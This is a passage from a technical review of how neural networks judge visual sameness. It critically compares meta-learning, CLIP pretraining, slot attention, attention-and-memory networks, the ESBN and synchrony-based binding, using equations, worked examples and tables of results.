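Gupta and colleagues apply MAML to same and different by treating each drawing style as a task, so each training episode contains images in only one style. In the inner loop, a copy of the network takes one gradient step, with step size $\alpha$ = 0.01, on a support set of 4, 6, 8 or 10 labelled images, half "same" and half "different". The outer loop then measures the copy's loss on a query set of three other images and adjusts the starting weights to reduce it.

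Gupta and colleagues expect this to encourage abstraction, because what a network learns from the support set is useful only if it helps with other images. For a small step, the loss on the query set is approximately

$$L_Q\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_S(\theta)\big)\approx L_Q(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla L_Q(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_S(\theta)$$

where $L_S$ and $L_Q$ are the losses on the support and query sets. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second favours weights at which the same small change would improve the answers on both sets, which is less likely if the network is memorising individual images. But both sets in an episode share a style, so a feature that works only for arrows can satisfy this condition in an episode of arrows. The only link between styles is that they share the starting weights.

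### Ten drawing styles

Gupta and colleagues used networks with two, four and six convolutional layers, modelled on those of Kim and colleagues. They generated 1,000 episodes in each of ten styles: problem 1 and the nine that Puebla and Bowers added. If the four sizes of support set were equally common, each style had about 10,000 images. For comparison, they merged the episodes into one large set and trained the same architectures on it in the ordinary way.

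After ordinary training, average accuracy on new images in these familiar styles was almost exactly 50 per cent at all three depths. The main exceptions were the two-layer network's good results on scrambled shapes and on lines, the two styles in which a network can succeed without comparing shapes. Gupta and colleagues suggest a different reason for these results, which is that both styles contain only straight lines at right angles, and a shallow network might detect these more easily.

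Meta-learning greatly improved the deepest network's accuracy. The two-layer network still performed at chance on most styles, but accuracy rose with depth, and the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten. Gupta and colleagues then trained the six-layer network on nine styles at a time and tested it on the tenth. Its accuracy was about 95 per cent or more for every left-out style except arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. They plot those three results without giving the values, but report that accuracy was lowest on lines and was consistently above chance even there.

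So a small convolutional network can judge sameness in these drawings when a different algorithm trains it. The network also needed far fewer images than Kim and colleagues used for each SVRT problem.

The high scores on left-out styles are less impressive because six of the ten styles are variations on polygons. When Gupta and colleagues left out filled polygons, for example, the network still trained on five other kinds of polygon. Accuracy was lowest on the three styles whose "different" pairs are near-copies, where a rough comparison is least likely to be enough.

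The effect of depth also shows that architecture still mattered. Gupta and colleagues attribute this effect to deeper networks having more weights, but that is doubtful if their layers have the sizes given earlier for the four-layer SVRT network. After two rounds of convolution and pooling, an SVRT image yields 30×30 positions with 24 numbers at each, and connecting these to 1,024 units takes about 22 million weights. After four rounds, the same connection takes only 3.5 million.

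Receptive fields are a more likely reason. They are 12 pixels wide after two rounds and 48 after four. By the same formula, they reach 128 pixels, the full width of an SVRT image, at the sixth convolution. The last filters of a six-layer network can then cover both shapes wherever they are, whereas in a two-layer network nearly all the comparison has to happen in the fully connected layers.

### A few labelled examples of the new style

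Puebla and Bowers tested their networks on new styles without giving them any labelled examples. Gupta and colleagues' test after meta-learning was apparently easier. They describe the network as training on each episode's support set before it classifies the query images, and they used the same settings when they left a style out of meta-learning. A network tested on arrows, for example, would first have trained on between 4 and 10 labelled images of arrows. The article gives no results without this step.

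Ten images are far too few to teach a network what sameness is, but they could correct a badly placed cut-off between "same" and "different". A ResNet-50 trained to compare photographs of objects was 50.1 per cent accurate on curves but had an AUC of 0.83. If its scores for the two kinds of image are normally distributed with equal spread, a better cut-off alone would raise its accuracy to about 75 per cent.

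A single step with a learning rate of 0.01 can move the cut-off a long way because it changes all the weights leading to an output at once. Suppose the 1,024 units below the output have values near 1, and the network confidently answers "same" to every support image. Half of those answers are wrong, so the average error is 0.5, and one step lowers the "same" output for similar images by about 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,024 ≈ 5.

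The labelled images can also settle what counts as different. Problem 1 gives a network little reason to treat mirror images as different, but one labelled pair from the lines style gives it a reason. The networks in Puebla and Bowers' tests never received this information.

None of this explains the whole result. A better cut-off alone would not take a network from 75 to 95 per cent, so the starting weights must already have supported fairly accurate comparisons. People in the SVRT study also learned from feedback on their answers, so it is reasonable to give a network a few examples. But success with ten labels in a new style is a weaker form of transfer than success with none. Testing the meta-trained network without the inner step, or giving an ordinarily trained ResNet the same labelled examples, would show how much the labels contributed.

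### How much credit belongs to meta-learning?

Gupta and colleagues matched the training images carefully and say that only the optimisation algorithm differed. But the learning rate also differed, at 0.001 in ordinary training and 0.0001 in the outer loop of meta-learning. Grouping the images into episodes could have mattered too, because batch normalisation rescales a network's signals using averages over the images it processes together, and those averages change when all the images share a style. A cleaner comparison would keep the episodes and the outer learning rate but set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes only the inner loop.

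The near-chance results are believable for these particular networks, given how badly Kim and colleagues' versions did on problem 1. But the results are a poor guide to what ordinary training can do for convolutional networks in general. Messina and colleagues' ResNet-18 learned problem 1 from random weights by ordinary training, and Puebla and Bowers found that pretrained ResNets also learn these drawing styles.

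Ordinary training can produce much of the transfer. When Puebla and Bowers trained a ResNet-50 on all the styles but one and tested it on the one left out, it did poorly only on lines. Gupta and colleagues report that their small network, which had no pretraining, outperformed the ResNets by significant margins on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. That may be true, but the comparison is loose because Puebla and Bowers measured AUC with no labels from the new style, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy after their network had probably been given several labelled images.

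Meta-learning is one of several ways to improve a convolutional network's judgements of sameness, and may be an especially efficient one for small networks. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet. Gupta and colleagues didn't include rectangles, straight lines, connected squares or connected circles, which were harder for the ResNets. Testing meta-trained networks on these would also be useful.

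### Did the network learn to represent objects?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that their networks learned a version of same and different abstract enough to apply to new types of shape. But they measured only accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether the networks divide an image into objects.

A network could judge same and different in new styles without binding image regions to objects. A subtraction template works for any pattern its filters can describe, so good general filters combined with templates for many arrangements would handle both polygons and arrows. Sliding a copy of the image over the original doesn't depend on the style either. The study doesn't rule out templates, because Gupta and colleagues left only styles out of training, not particular distances between the shapes.

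The meta-trained network has the same architecture as the networks that failed after ordinary training, so the lack of a built-in binding mechanism can't by itself explain why they failed. This is true whether or not the meta-trained network separates the objects.

### Learning from photographs and captions first

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues kept the ordinary learning algorithm and varied what the networks had learned before the same-different task. Some networks started from random weights. Others had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, and a third group had been trained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images with their captions. CLIP used 400 million images, compared with 1.2 million for the ImageNet version of ResNet-50.

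They trained ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on four kinds of object: curves like those of problem 1 but with thicker lines, handwritten characters, shapes with colour and texture, and photographs of objects on a white background. Each training set had 6,400 images made from 1,200 objects, and the test images showed objects that were not in the training set. They tried several learning rates and optimisation methods for each network, then trained the best version five times and reported the median accuracy.

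When trained from random weights, ResNet-50 did no better than chance on new curves, although its training loss fell to zero because it had memorised the training images. This differs from PSVRT, where the supply of new images never ran out and many networks never started to learn. Pretraining on ImageNet raised ResNet-50's accuracy on new curves substantially, and CLIP training raised it to 97.7 per cent. ResNet-18 learned problem 1 from random weights when it had 400,000 drawings, so one benefit of pretraining seems to be that a network needs far fewer drawings.

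Transfer to other kinds of object was harder, and the ImageNet version of ResNet-50 struggled with it even after learning to compare curves. Similarly, in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, networks that had learned from ImageNet performed near chance on new shapes. Those networks also learned a relation based on the number of sides in polygons with three to five sides, then fell to chance on polygons with six to ten, so weak transfer is not limited to sameness.

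The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the networks with CLIP training. A test is in-distribution when the training and test objects are of the same kind.

| Network | Trained on | Tested on curves | Tested on characters | Tested on coloured shapes | Tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Curves | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Characters | 82.1 | 97.4 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
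| ResNet-50 | Coloured shapes | 56.0 | 78.1 | 98.1 | 96.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 50.1 | 59.3 | 93.4 | 97.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Curves | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| ViT-B/16 | Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The convolutional network transferred well in several cases. After training on characters, it averaged 88.9 per cent on the other three kinds of object, which is evidence against the view that ordinary convolutional networks can't generalise the relation at all. However, two of the five runs did substantially worse than the rest, so this result was less reliable than the median suggests.

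Tartaglini and colleagues emphasise that the transformer did best, averaging 97.8 per cent on unfamiliar objects after training on curves. But one of its five runs was much worse, and its advantage depends heavily on the training images. Averaged over all four training sets, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of object was about 79 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer.

Both networks transferred better from plain drawings to photographs than the other way round, probably because colour and texture make objects easier to tell apart. In a separate test, a CLIP-trained transformer that had learned from coloured shapes answered "same" 89 per cent of the time when colour and texture matched but the shapes differed. After training on plain grey silhouettes, it made this mistake only 2 per cent of the time.

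But colour and texture can't account for most of ResNet-50's difficulty. After training on coloured shapes, its accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower on grey silhouettes than on new coloured shapes, but 42 points lower on curves. Silhouettes have no more colour or texture than curves, so the larger drop must have another cause, such as unfamiliar thin lines or a cut-off unsuited to them, neither of which has much to do with binding.

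A test with more realistic images separated the two architectures more clearly. Tartaglini and colleagues made 1,024 computer-generated pictures of pairs of three-dimensional objects on a table. The objects could be rotated, partly hidden by each other or lit differently, so two copies of one object never matched pixel for pixel. Without further training, the CLIP-trained transformers reached a median accuracy of 80 to 90 per cent, while the CLIP-trained ResNets did not transfer consistently. A method that compares raw patterns at two locations would fail on these images. A network that separated the objects perfectly would also fail if it represented each one differently when it turned.

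The study doesn't establish which part of CLIP training helps. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest it may be the number of images, their variety, or captions that contain phrases such as "two of". They also suggest that the transformer may do better because it can compare any two patches of an image in its first layer, while a convolutional network can compare distant patches only in its deeper layers. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, because ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with slightly more weights than ViT-B/16, was less accurate than the transformer on new objects of the kind used in training when both had learned from ImageNet.

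The ResNet's improvement may not be due to training alone. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over all positions, but OpenAI's CLIP version uses an attention layer there instead. If Tartaglini and colleagues kept that layer, their best convolutional network differed from the ImageNet version in architecture as well as training, and attention may partly explain its better transfer.

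## Networks built to separate objects

If convolutional networks misjudge sameness because they don't bind image regions to objects, a network with a built-in binding mechanism should do better, especially on unfamiliar shapes. Researchers have built many such networks since about 2020. Most either divide the image among a fixed number of slots or attend to one object at a time and store information about each. A smaller group marks the units that represent the same object by giving them a shared rhythm of activity.

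### Slots that compete for the image

A slot is a list of numbers that can hold a description of any one object. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the best-known way of filling slots. Their module takes the last feature maps of a convolutional network, with information about position added at each location, and starts with $K$ slots of random numbers. In each round it works out how much of every location belongs to every slot, then averages the features that each slot has won:

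$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,k_i\cdot q_j/\sqrt{D}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{\,k_i\cdot q_l/\sqrt{D}}},\qquad u_j=\frac{\sum_i A_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i A_{ij}}$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are two learned transformations of the features at location $i$, and $q_j$ is a learned transformation of slot $j$. Each is a list of $D$ numbers. $A_{ij}$ is the share of location $i$ that goes to slot $j$. Each location's shares add up to one, so a slot can get a larger share of a location only if other slots get less. A small recurrent network then combines the average $u_j$ with the slot's previous contents, and the next round begins.

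A simplified case shows how the competition separates two curves. Suppose each location has a single number, its horizontal position. Two pieces of the left curve are at −2 and −1, and two pieces of the right curve are at 1 and 2. Slot A starts at 0.5 and slot B at −0.1, and each new average simply replaces the slot's old number. For the piece at 2, slot A's share is

$$\frac{e^{2\times 0.5}}{e^{2\times 0.5}+e^{2\times(-0.1)}}=\frac{2.72}{2.72+0.82}\approx 0.77$$

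The table gives slot A's share of each piece over three rounds. Slot B gets the rest.

| Position of the piece | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Slot A after the round | 0.68 | 1.17 | 1.39 |

Slot B ends at −1.39, so each slot has moved close to the centre of one curve. The slots can separate because their random starting numbers differ. If both had started with the same number, each would have received half of every piece and they would have stayed identical.

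The example uses position because nothing else distinguishes the curves in a "same" image. A real slot network learns which features to group by. Usually, a decoder turns each slot into a partial picture, and training adjusts the network's weights until the partial pictures add up to the original image. This training needs no labels showing where the objects are, but the network doesn't always find them. In one of five runs on images of simple block shapes, the network of Locatello and colleagues cut the image into stripes.

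Slots provide two of the things that Greff and colleagues ask for, separate descriptions and a common format, since every slot uses the same weights. They don't provide a comparison. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, therefore added one. For each pair of slots $j$ and $k$, their network computes

$$r_{jk}=(z_jW_z\cdot z_kW_z)\,W_r+m_jW_m+m_kW_m$$

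where $z$ describes an object's features, $m$ describes its position, and each $W$ is a set of learned weights. The inner product reduces everything about the two objects' features to one number. The position terms record which pair the number belongs to, and a transformer turns the results for all pairs into an answer. The designers called the network OCRA, but another network has the same name, so Puebla and Bowers call this one OCRAbs.

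### Looking at one object at a time

Adeli, Ahn and Zelinsky built the other OCRA, described in *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*. It takes a series of glimpses, ten for problem 1 of the SVRT. Each glimpse is a grid of 18×18 samples from a window of variable size, so a wide window gives a blurred overview and a narrow one gives detail.

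A small convolutional network processes the glimpse and passes the result to a recurrent layer. The network then sorts the features into four large capsules, which work much like slots. Forty smaller capsules each predict what every large capsule should contain. If a small capsule's prediction matches the current contents of a large one, the connection between them grows stronger, and three rounds of this determine which features are grouped together. Only the most active large capsule reaches the decoder, which redraws that part of the image and chooses the next window.

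In the same-different task, two of OCRA's four capsules serve as the answers "same" and "different". OCRA has no built-in way to compare curves, so it has to learn one. It attends to one curve, keeps that curve's features in its recurrent layers, and then attends to the other. If the second curve matches the first, the network sends the second curve's features to the "same" capsule. Otherwise, it sends them to the "different" capsule.

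OCRA was right on 99.1 per cent of new images of problem 1, as was a ResNet-18. Its accuracy fell to 91.4 per cent when Adeli and colleagues replaced the capsules with ordinary layers, and to 92.1 per cent when they removed a feedback connection from the decoder. Both parts therefore help, though the network stays well above chance with either one missing. After training on nine drawing styles, OCRA and the ResNet-18 were both nearly perfect on new images in those styles, but OCRA did significantly better than the ResNet-18 on most of the four new styles (rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles). It redrew the new shapes less well than familiar ones.

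Vaishnav and Serre (2022), in *GAMR*, use a softer kind of attention. A convolutional network produces an 8×8 grid with 128 features at each position. At step $t$, a recurrent controller produces a query $q_t$, and the network computes

$$a_{t,p}=\sum_{c}\mathrm{LN}(x_p+q_t)_c,\qquad z_t=\sum_p a_{t,p}\,x_p$$

where $x_p$ is the list of features at position $p$, LN rescales a list to a standard average and spread, and the first sum runs over the entries of that list. The result $z_t$ is a weighted total of the whole grid, and the network adds it to a memory. After four steps, a small network compares every pair of entries in the memory. That makes 16 ordered pairs, whereas a relation network would compare all 4,096 pairs of grid positions. Nothing forces a step to select exactly one object, because the weights can spread over several positions.

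GAMR needs few examples. With 500 training images per problem, its average accuracy on the SVRT's same-different problems was at least 15 per cent higher than that of the other networks tested. With 1,000 images, guided attention improved accuracy by 35.6 per cent on same-different problems and 10.4 per cent on spatial ones, relative to a version without attention or memory. The binding explanation predicts this larger gain on same-different problems, although the spatial scores were already high and had less room to rise.

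Vaishnav and Serre also tested networks on problems they hadn't trained on. After training on problem 21, which uses rotated and resized copies, GAMR scored 90.5 per cent on problem 15, which asks whether four shapes are identical. ResNet-50 scored 49.8 per cent. They conclude that ResNet-50 memorises features specific to each task, but some of their results don't fit this conclusion. After training on problem 1, ResNet-50 scored 73.0 per cent on problem 5 and GAMR scored 72.1 per cent. When trained on problem 5 and tested on problem 1, both scored about 92 per cent. All these problems use the same kind of curve, so the test covers transfer between rules but not between drawing styles.

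### A memory that compares whole pictures

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) seemed to offer the strongest evidence for binding, because it judged new characters perfectly after training on only two. Its controller never receives the items' descriptions, only their labels and a confidence value for the match. If the two descriptions are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the confidence is

$$c=\sigma\big(\gamma\,(z_1\cdot z_2)+\beta\big)$$

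where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The comparison is therefore built in. So is the separation, since Webb and colleagues gave the network each character in an image of its own, always in the same place.

Vaishnav and Serre shifted each character at random by up to five pixels. The ESBN, a transformer and a relation network had scored perfectly on centred characters, but all three fell to near chance on the same-different task when the two copies no longer lined up, even though the networks still received one character at a time.

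In *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023), Puebla and Bowers tested the ESBN on the curves of problem 1, and it stayed at chance in every drawing style. Their later study, *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, explains why, using two versions of the task with one curve per image. In the first, each curve was centred in its image, and ten copies of the ESBN learned the task in fewer than 20 passes through the data, then transferred perfectly to all 13 other styles. In the second, the curves were placed at random, and the network couldn't learn the task at all.

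Training had left the convolutional part of the ESBN almost unchanged. The learning took place in the controller, which only had to learn that a certain confidence value means "same". Puebla and Bowers then gave the trained networks pairs of random noise images, where the second was a copy of the first with some pixels inverted. The predicted probability of "same" was almost 1 for exact copies but dropped to almost 0 when a single pixel was inverted.

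Puebla and Bowers attribute this to the inner product, which drops when two descriptions differ. But a difference of one pixel in thousands should hardly change an inner product. A likelier cause is the normalisation step that Webb and colleagues applied to their networks, if Puebla and Bowers kept it. This step turns even the slightest difference between two items in a feature into 1 for one item and −1 for the other. If one pixel slightly alters all 128 features, the inner product falls from 0, its value for identical images, to −128.

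Webb, Mondal and Cohen accept that the ESBN depends on objects that someone has already separated. Puebla and Bowers argue that even this credits the network with too much, because it compares whole canvases rather than the objects on them. They are right about the network they tested, because its check for exact equality fails as soon as anything moves, and an object that moves is still the same object. With this check, the ESBN was still the only network in their study that transferred perfectly to every style of drawing, so success on unfamiliar drawings doesn't show that a network compares objects.

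### Four tasks from research on animals

The designers of these networks mostly tested them on tasks they chose themselves. In the 2023 study, Puebla and Bowers gave several of the networks the same tests, training ten copies of each on problem 1 and testing them on the 13 other styles. Slot attention, GAMR and OCRA tended to do better than ResNet-50 on the styles where ResNet-50 did worst, but no network was highly accurate on all of them.

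The 2024 study used four tasks based on work by the psychologist David Premack on reasoning in primates. The first two are the usual same-different task and match-to-sample, where the network picks which of two lower shapes matches the upper one. In relational match-to-sample, each of the three shapes becomes a pair. If the shapes in the upper pair are identical, the network should pick the lower pair whose shapes are also identical. Because this task takes six shapes, Puebla and Bowers added an easier one with four, which they call second-order same-different, where the network judges whether two pairs show the same relation.

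More species pass match-to-sample than the same-different task, and fewer still pass relational match-to-sample. Children also master the tasks in that order. In match-to-sample, an animal can choose whichever option looks more like the sample. In the relational version, it has to work out two or more relations and compare them.

The networks learned each task from the curves of problem 1, using 28,000 to 196,000 training images depending on the task. The table gives their average accuracy (%) on the 13 other styles. SA-RN is a relation network that compares slots instead of grid positions.

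| Network | Match-to-sample | Same-different | Second-order same-different | Relational match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| SA-RN | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| OCRAbs | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
| OCRA | 86.4 | 75.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |
| GAMR | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |

The match-to-sample task provides the strongest evidence for the binding explanation. All the networks were about 99 per cent accurate on new curves, but on unfamiliar styles those with an object mechanism were at least 16 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50. Separating objects may not explain this lead, because each shape in this task always lies within its own 64-pixel-wide region, so a plain network could keep the shapes apart by region alone. ResNet-50's trouble with unfamiliar styles must then come at least partly from how it describes or compares the shapes.

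In the same-different task, the advantage shrinks to between 5 and 11 points for three of the networks and disappears for SA-RN. A badly placed cut-off between "same" and "different" may account for some of the drop, since match-to-sample doesn't need one. SA-RN lost more than 14 points between the two tasks. Its slots may therefore describe unfamiliar shapes well enough to rank them by similarity, but not well enough for a threshold learned from curves to work. This is a guess, because Puebla and Bowers report accuracy and not AUC.

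The scores also vary more between styles than the averages show. A network that was perfect on six styles and guessed on the other seven would average 73 per cent, about what OCRAbs scored. GAMR, the best of these networks on the same-different task, did worst on filled shapes. These come from the same program as the irregular polygons but are solid black. Filling a polygon doesn't make it harder to separate from its neighbour, so GAMR's low score suggests that unfamiliar features caused the difficulty.

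The tasks with more shapes are harder to reconcile with the binding explanation, because networks that separate objects should have a larger advantage when there are more objects to keep apart. SA-RN never learned either task, even for the familiar curves. On new curves, OCRA reached only 75.8 per cent in the second-order task and 63.4 per cent in relational match-to-sample, while the plain ResNet-50 reached 99.0 and 93.3 per cent. A vision transformer that had learned to match images with captions, and has no slots, capsules or memory, had the best average on unfamiliar styles in relational match-to-sample, at 70.7 per cent.

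Differences in training weaken this comparison. ResNet-50 was pretrained on photographs, whereas SA-RN, OCRA and GAMR started from random weights. The slots of OCRAbs were pretrained to reconstruct images from the SVRT, which are all drawn in one style, so they had little preparation for other styles. Puebla and Bowers also mostly used the settings from each network's original paper, which may not suit tasks with six shapes. The results show that these object mechanisms, trained in these ways, don't produce a general concept of sameness, but they are weaker evidence about what the mechanisms could do after broader training.

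In a further experiment that partly tested that possibility, Puebla and Bowers trained ResNet-50, GAMR and the vision transformer on many styles together and tested them on rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. GAMR did best overall, especially in match-to-sample, but it was still clearly less accurate on these than on the styles it had trained on.

To examine whether the networks separated the objects, Puebla and Bowers made maps estimating how much each pixel contributed to an answer. For ResNet-50, the contributions were spread over the whole canvas, while for the networks with object mechanisms they were mostly on the shapes, even in unfamiliar styles. Puebla and Bowers take this as a sign that the networks with object mechanisms segregate objects well but fail to extract relations from them. The maps support a more limited conclusion, because they don't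 show which pixels a network treated as belonging together. A network that ignored the blank background but mixed up the features of the two shapes could produce the same maps.

They also argue that the networks lack a representation of the structure within each object. Evidence suggests that people represent even a simple outline as an arrangement of smoothly curved segments. Slot networks and their relatives only cluster pixels by features such as colour and position, and are not designed to represent how an object's parts fit together. This is consistent with the Siamese networks' trouble with scrambled shapes, which occurred even when each object was shown in a separate image.

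### The same slots with different comparisons

A more direct test of how much separation contributes is to keep the slots fixed and change what comes after them. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) compiles results that come close to this. The task uses the 100 characters from the ESBN experiments, but both characters now appear in one image, so the network has to separate them itself. The networks are trained on five characters and tested on the other 95. The table lists networks that use a slot attention module pretrained to reconstruct images.

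| What follows the slots | Accuracy on new characters (%) |
|---|---|
| Interaction network | 59.2 |
| GAMR's attention and memory | 63.0 |
| Transformer | 68.5 |
| Relation network | 77.3 |
| Inner products and a transformer (OCRAbs) | 88.0 |
| Bit-by-bit comparison (SLOT-DWN) | 98.6 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so networks with the same kind of slots range from slightly better than chance to almost perfect. The two best networks are those with a built-in comparison of matching features. Slots don't always help. GAMR scored 83.5 per cent without them, about 20 points more than with them, and a plain ResNet-50 scored 66.6 per cent, better than two of the slot networks.

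Eren and colleagues' network, SLOT-DWN, converts each number in a slot into bits, one per threshold. With thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the number 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0. A table with four entries then takes one bit from the first object and the corresponding bit from the second. To detect a difference, the table only has to learn to output 1 for 01 and 10, and 0 for 00 and 11. The network uses the same tables for every pair of objects, so whatever they learn from five characters applies to all the others.

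The comparison may not be the only reason for the last ten points. Slot attention here has six slots, which make 15 pairs, but the image contains only two characters. Eren and colleagues discard slots that cover almost none of the image before comparing the rest. If two slots remain, there is only one pair to judge, whereas OCRAbs has to learn which of its pairs matter.

SLOT-DWN can separate two characters for itself, compare them and generalise from very few examples. This counters the complaint that networks like the ESBN succeed only because someone has cropped the objects for them. However, the new characters in the test are the same kind of drawing as those it was trained on. OCRAbs scored 88 per cent on this test but only 73.9 per cent on Puebla and Bowers' new styles, and nobody seems to have tried SLOT-DWN on those styles.

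A slot can also lose information about the object it represents. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, measured this in photographs, using networks that build slots from the features of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They compared each slot with a plain average of the DINOv2 features over the region assigned to that slot. For a method called FT-DINO with seven slots, a classifier identified the object's category 49.1 per cent of the time from the slot and 61.2 per cent from the average. The region was the same in both cases, so poor separation can't explain the gap. Another method, DINOSAUR, had no gap, which suggests that the loss depends on how a network learns to fill its slots.

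Dey and colleagues also found that a classifier using the original features of two image patches could determine whether they belonged to the same object more reliably than the slot assignments could. This comparison somewhat favours the original features, because the classifier was trained on images with every object marked and the slots were not.

### Binding by synchrony

Puebla and Bowers suggest that future networks might bind features by timing, the mechanism von der Malsburg favours for the brain. *Neuronal Synchrony in Complex-Valued Deep Networks* (2013) brought the idea into deep learning by giving each unit a strength, which shows how clearly a feature is present, and a phase, an angle that represents when a neuron would fire. Units that represent the same object should come to share a phase.

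In the earlier fruit code, a red apple with a green pear produced the same four numbers as a green apple with a red pear. Phases can distinguish the two scenes. In the first, "red" and "apple" might have phase 0°, while "green" and "pear" have phase 180°. A later unit that adds "red" to "apple" then gets 1 + 1 = 2. In the second, "red" and "apple" have opposite phases, so the unit gets 1 − 1 = 0. Synchrony can also bind objects to roles. In the models that *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) reviews, the same neurons represent "the monkey is larger than the lion" and its reverse, and the two differ only in which neurons fire together.

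The units have to reach suitable phases by influencing one another. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, adapted a standard model of how oscillators synchronise. In its simplest form, the phase $\theta_i$ of unit $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\omega_i+\sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

where $\omega_i$ is the unit's own rhythm and $K_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to unit $j$. Take two units with phases of 0 and 1 radian and no rhythm of their own. If $K$ is 0.5, one step of length 1 moves them to 0.42 and 0.58, so they nearly agree. If $K$ is −0.5, they move apart to −0.42 and 1.42. With positive connections within an object and negative ones between objects, repeated steps sort the units into groups. Miyato and colleagues report that their network is competitive with slot networks at discovering objects.

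Earlier synchrony networks worked only on simple greyscale images and in practice could represent fewer than three objects at once, according to Stanić, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) in *Contrastive Training of Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery*. Their new training method raised that number and extended the approach to colour images. Such networks still tended to merge objects of similar colour, which matters a great deal for judging sameness because identical objects, such as two black curves, also match in colour. SynCx, the network introduced by Gopalakrishnan, Stanić and colleagues (2024) in *Recurrent Complex-Weighted Autoencoders for Unsupervised Object Discovery*, avoids this error without extra supervision by passing the image through the same layers several times.

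None of these studies appears to include a same-different test like problem 1, in either a familiar style or a new one. The closest evidence comes from *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026), which tested SyncNet on Sort-of-CLEVR. SyncNet answered 97.0 per cent of questions about two objects correctly, the lowest score of the five relational networks compared, though within two points of the best. It scored 78.9 per cent on questions about three objects, and synchrony gave it no general advantage in reasoning.

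Phases could still help with sameness in a way that slots don't. A plain network that adds up its features over the whole image gets $\phi(A)+\phi(B)$, the sum of the two items' descriptions, whereas a comparison needs their difference. If synchrony gave one item a phase of 0° and the other 180°, the same addition would produce

$$\phi(A)+e^{i\pi}\phi(B)=\phi(A)-\phi(B)$$

The total would be zero for identical items wherever they were, because the signs would depend on the object, not its location. This would work only if an item's description stayed the same as it moved and the phases settled exactly half a cycle apart. PSVRT would be a good test, since the straining effect should then disappear as the images grow.

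## Object binding in vision transformers and vision-language models

Slot networks separate objects because their designers built in a mechanism for doing so. A vision transformer has no component dedicated to objects, but it can route information differently for each image, which Greff and colleagues consider difficult for ordinary networks. If a trained transformer groups image patches into objects, that ability must come largely from training.

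### How self-attention works

A vision transformer describes each patch of an image by a list of numbers, called its embedding, which includes a code for the patch's position. Self-attention then updates each embedding with information from the whole image. For patch $i$ with embedding $x_i$, the network computes

$$q_i=x_iW_Q,\qquad k_i=x_iW_K,\qquad v_i=x_iW_V$$

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad u_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

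The query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers. Together they determine $a_{ij}$, the share of patch $j$'s information $v_j$ in the result for patch $i$. The shares in each patch's result add up to one. Training fixes the three weight matrices, which are the same for every patch, but the network recalculates the shares for each image.

Suppose an image has four patches, $d$ is 1, and the query and key are both 2 for a patch with a sharp corner and 0 for a blank one. If the first and fourth patches contain corners, the first patch's shares are proportional to $e^4$, $e^0$, $e^0$ and $e^4$, which gives 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49. If the second corner moves to the third patch, its large share moves with it. The fixed weights of a convolutional filter or a fully connected unit can't adjust to the new distance between the corners in this way.

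Attention of this kind makes it easier to compare distant parts of an image, but it doesn't bind those parts to objects. The two corners may belong to different curves, and then the network has mixed features from two objects. Exact copies are especially easy to mix up. Li, Salehi and colleagues argue in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that two patches with the same embedding have the same query, and therefore the same attention shares and results. Only the position codes can then distinguish identical patches.

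### Objects first, then comparison

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini et al., 2024) examines how transformers solve the same-different task. In the basic task, each image contains two small objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the objects are "same" if both properties match. In a harder task, second-order same-different, the network judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Each network was trained on 6,400 images of one of these tasks, in most cases after pretraining on other images.

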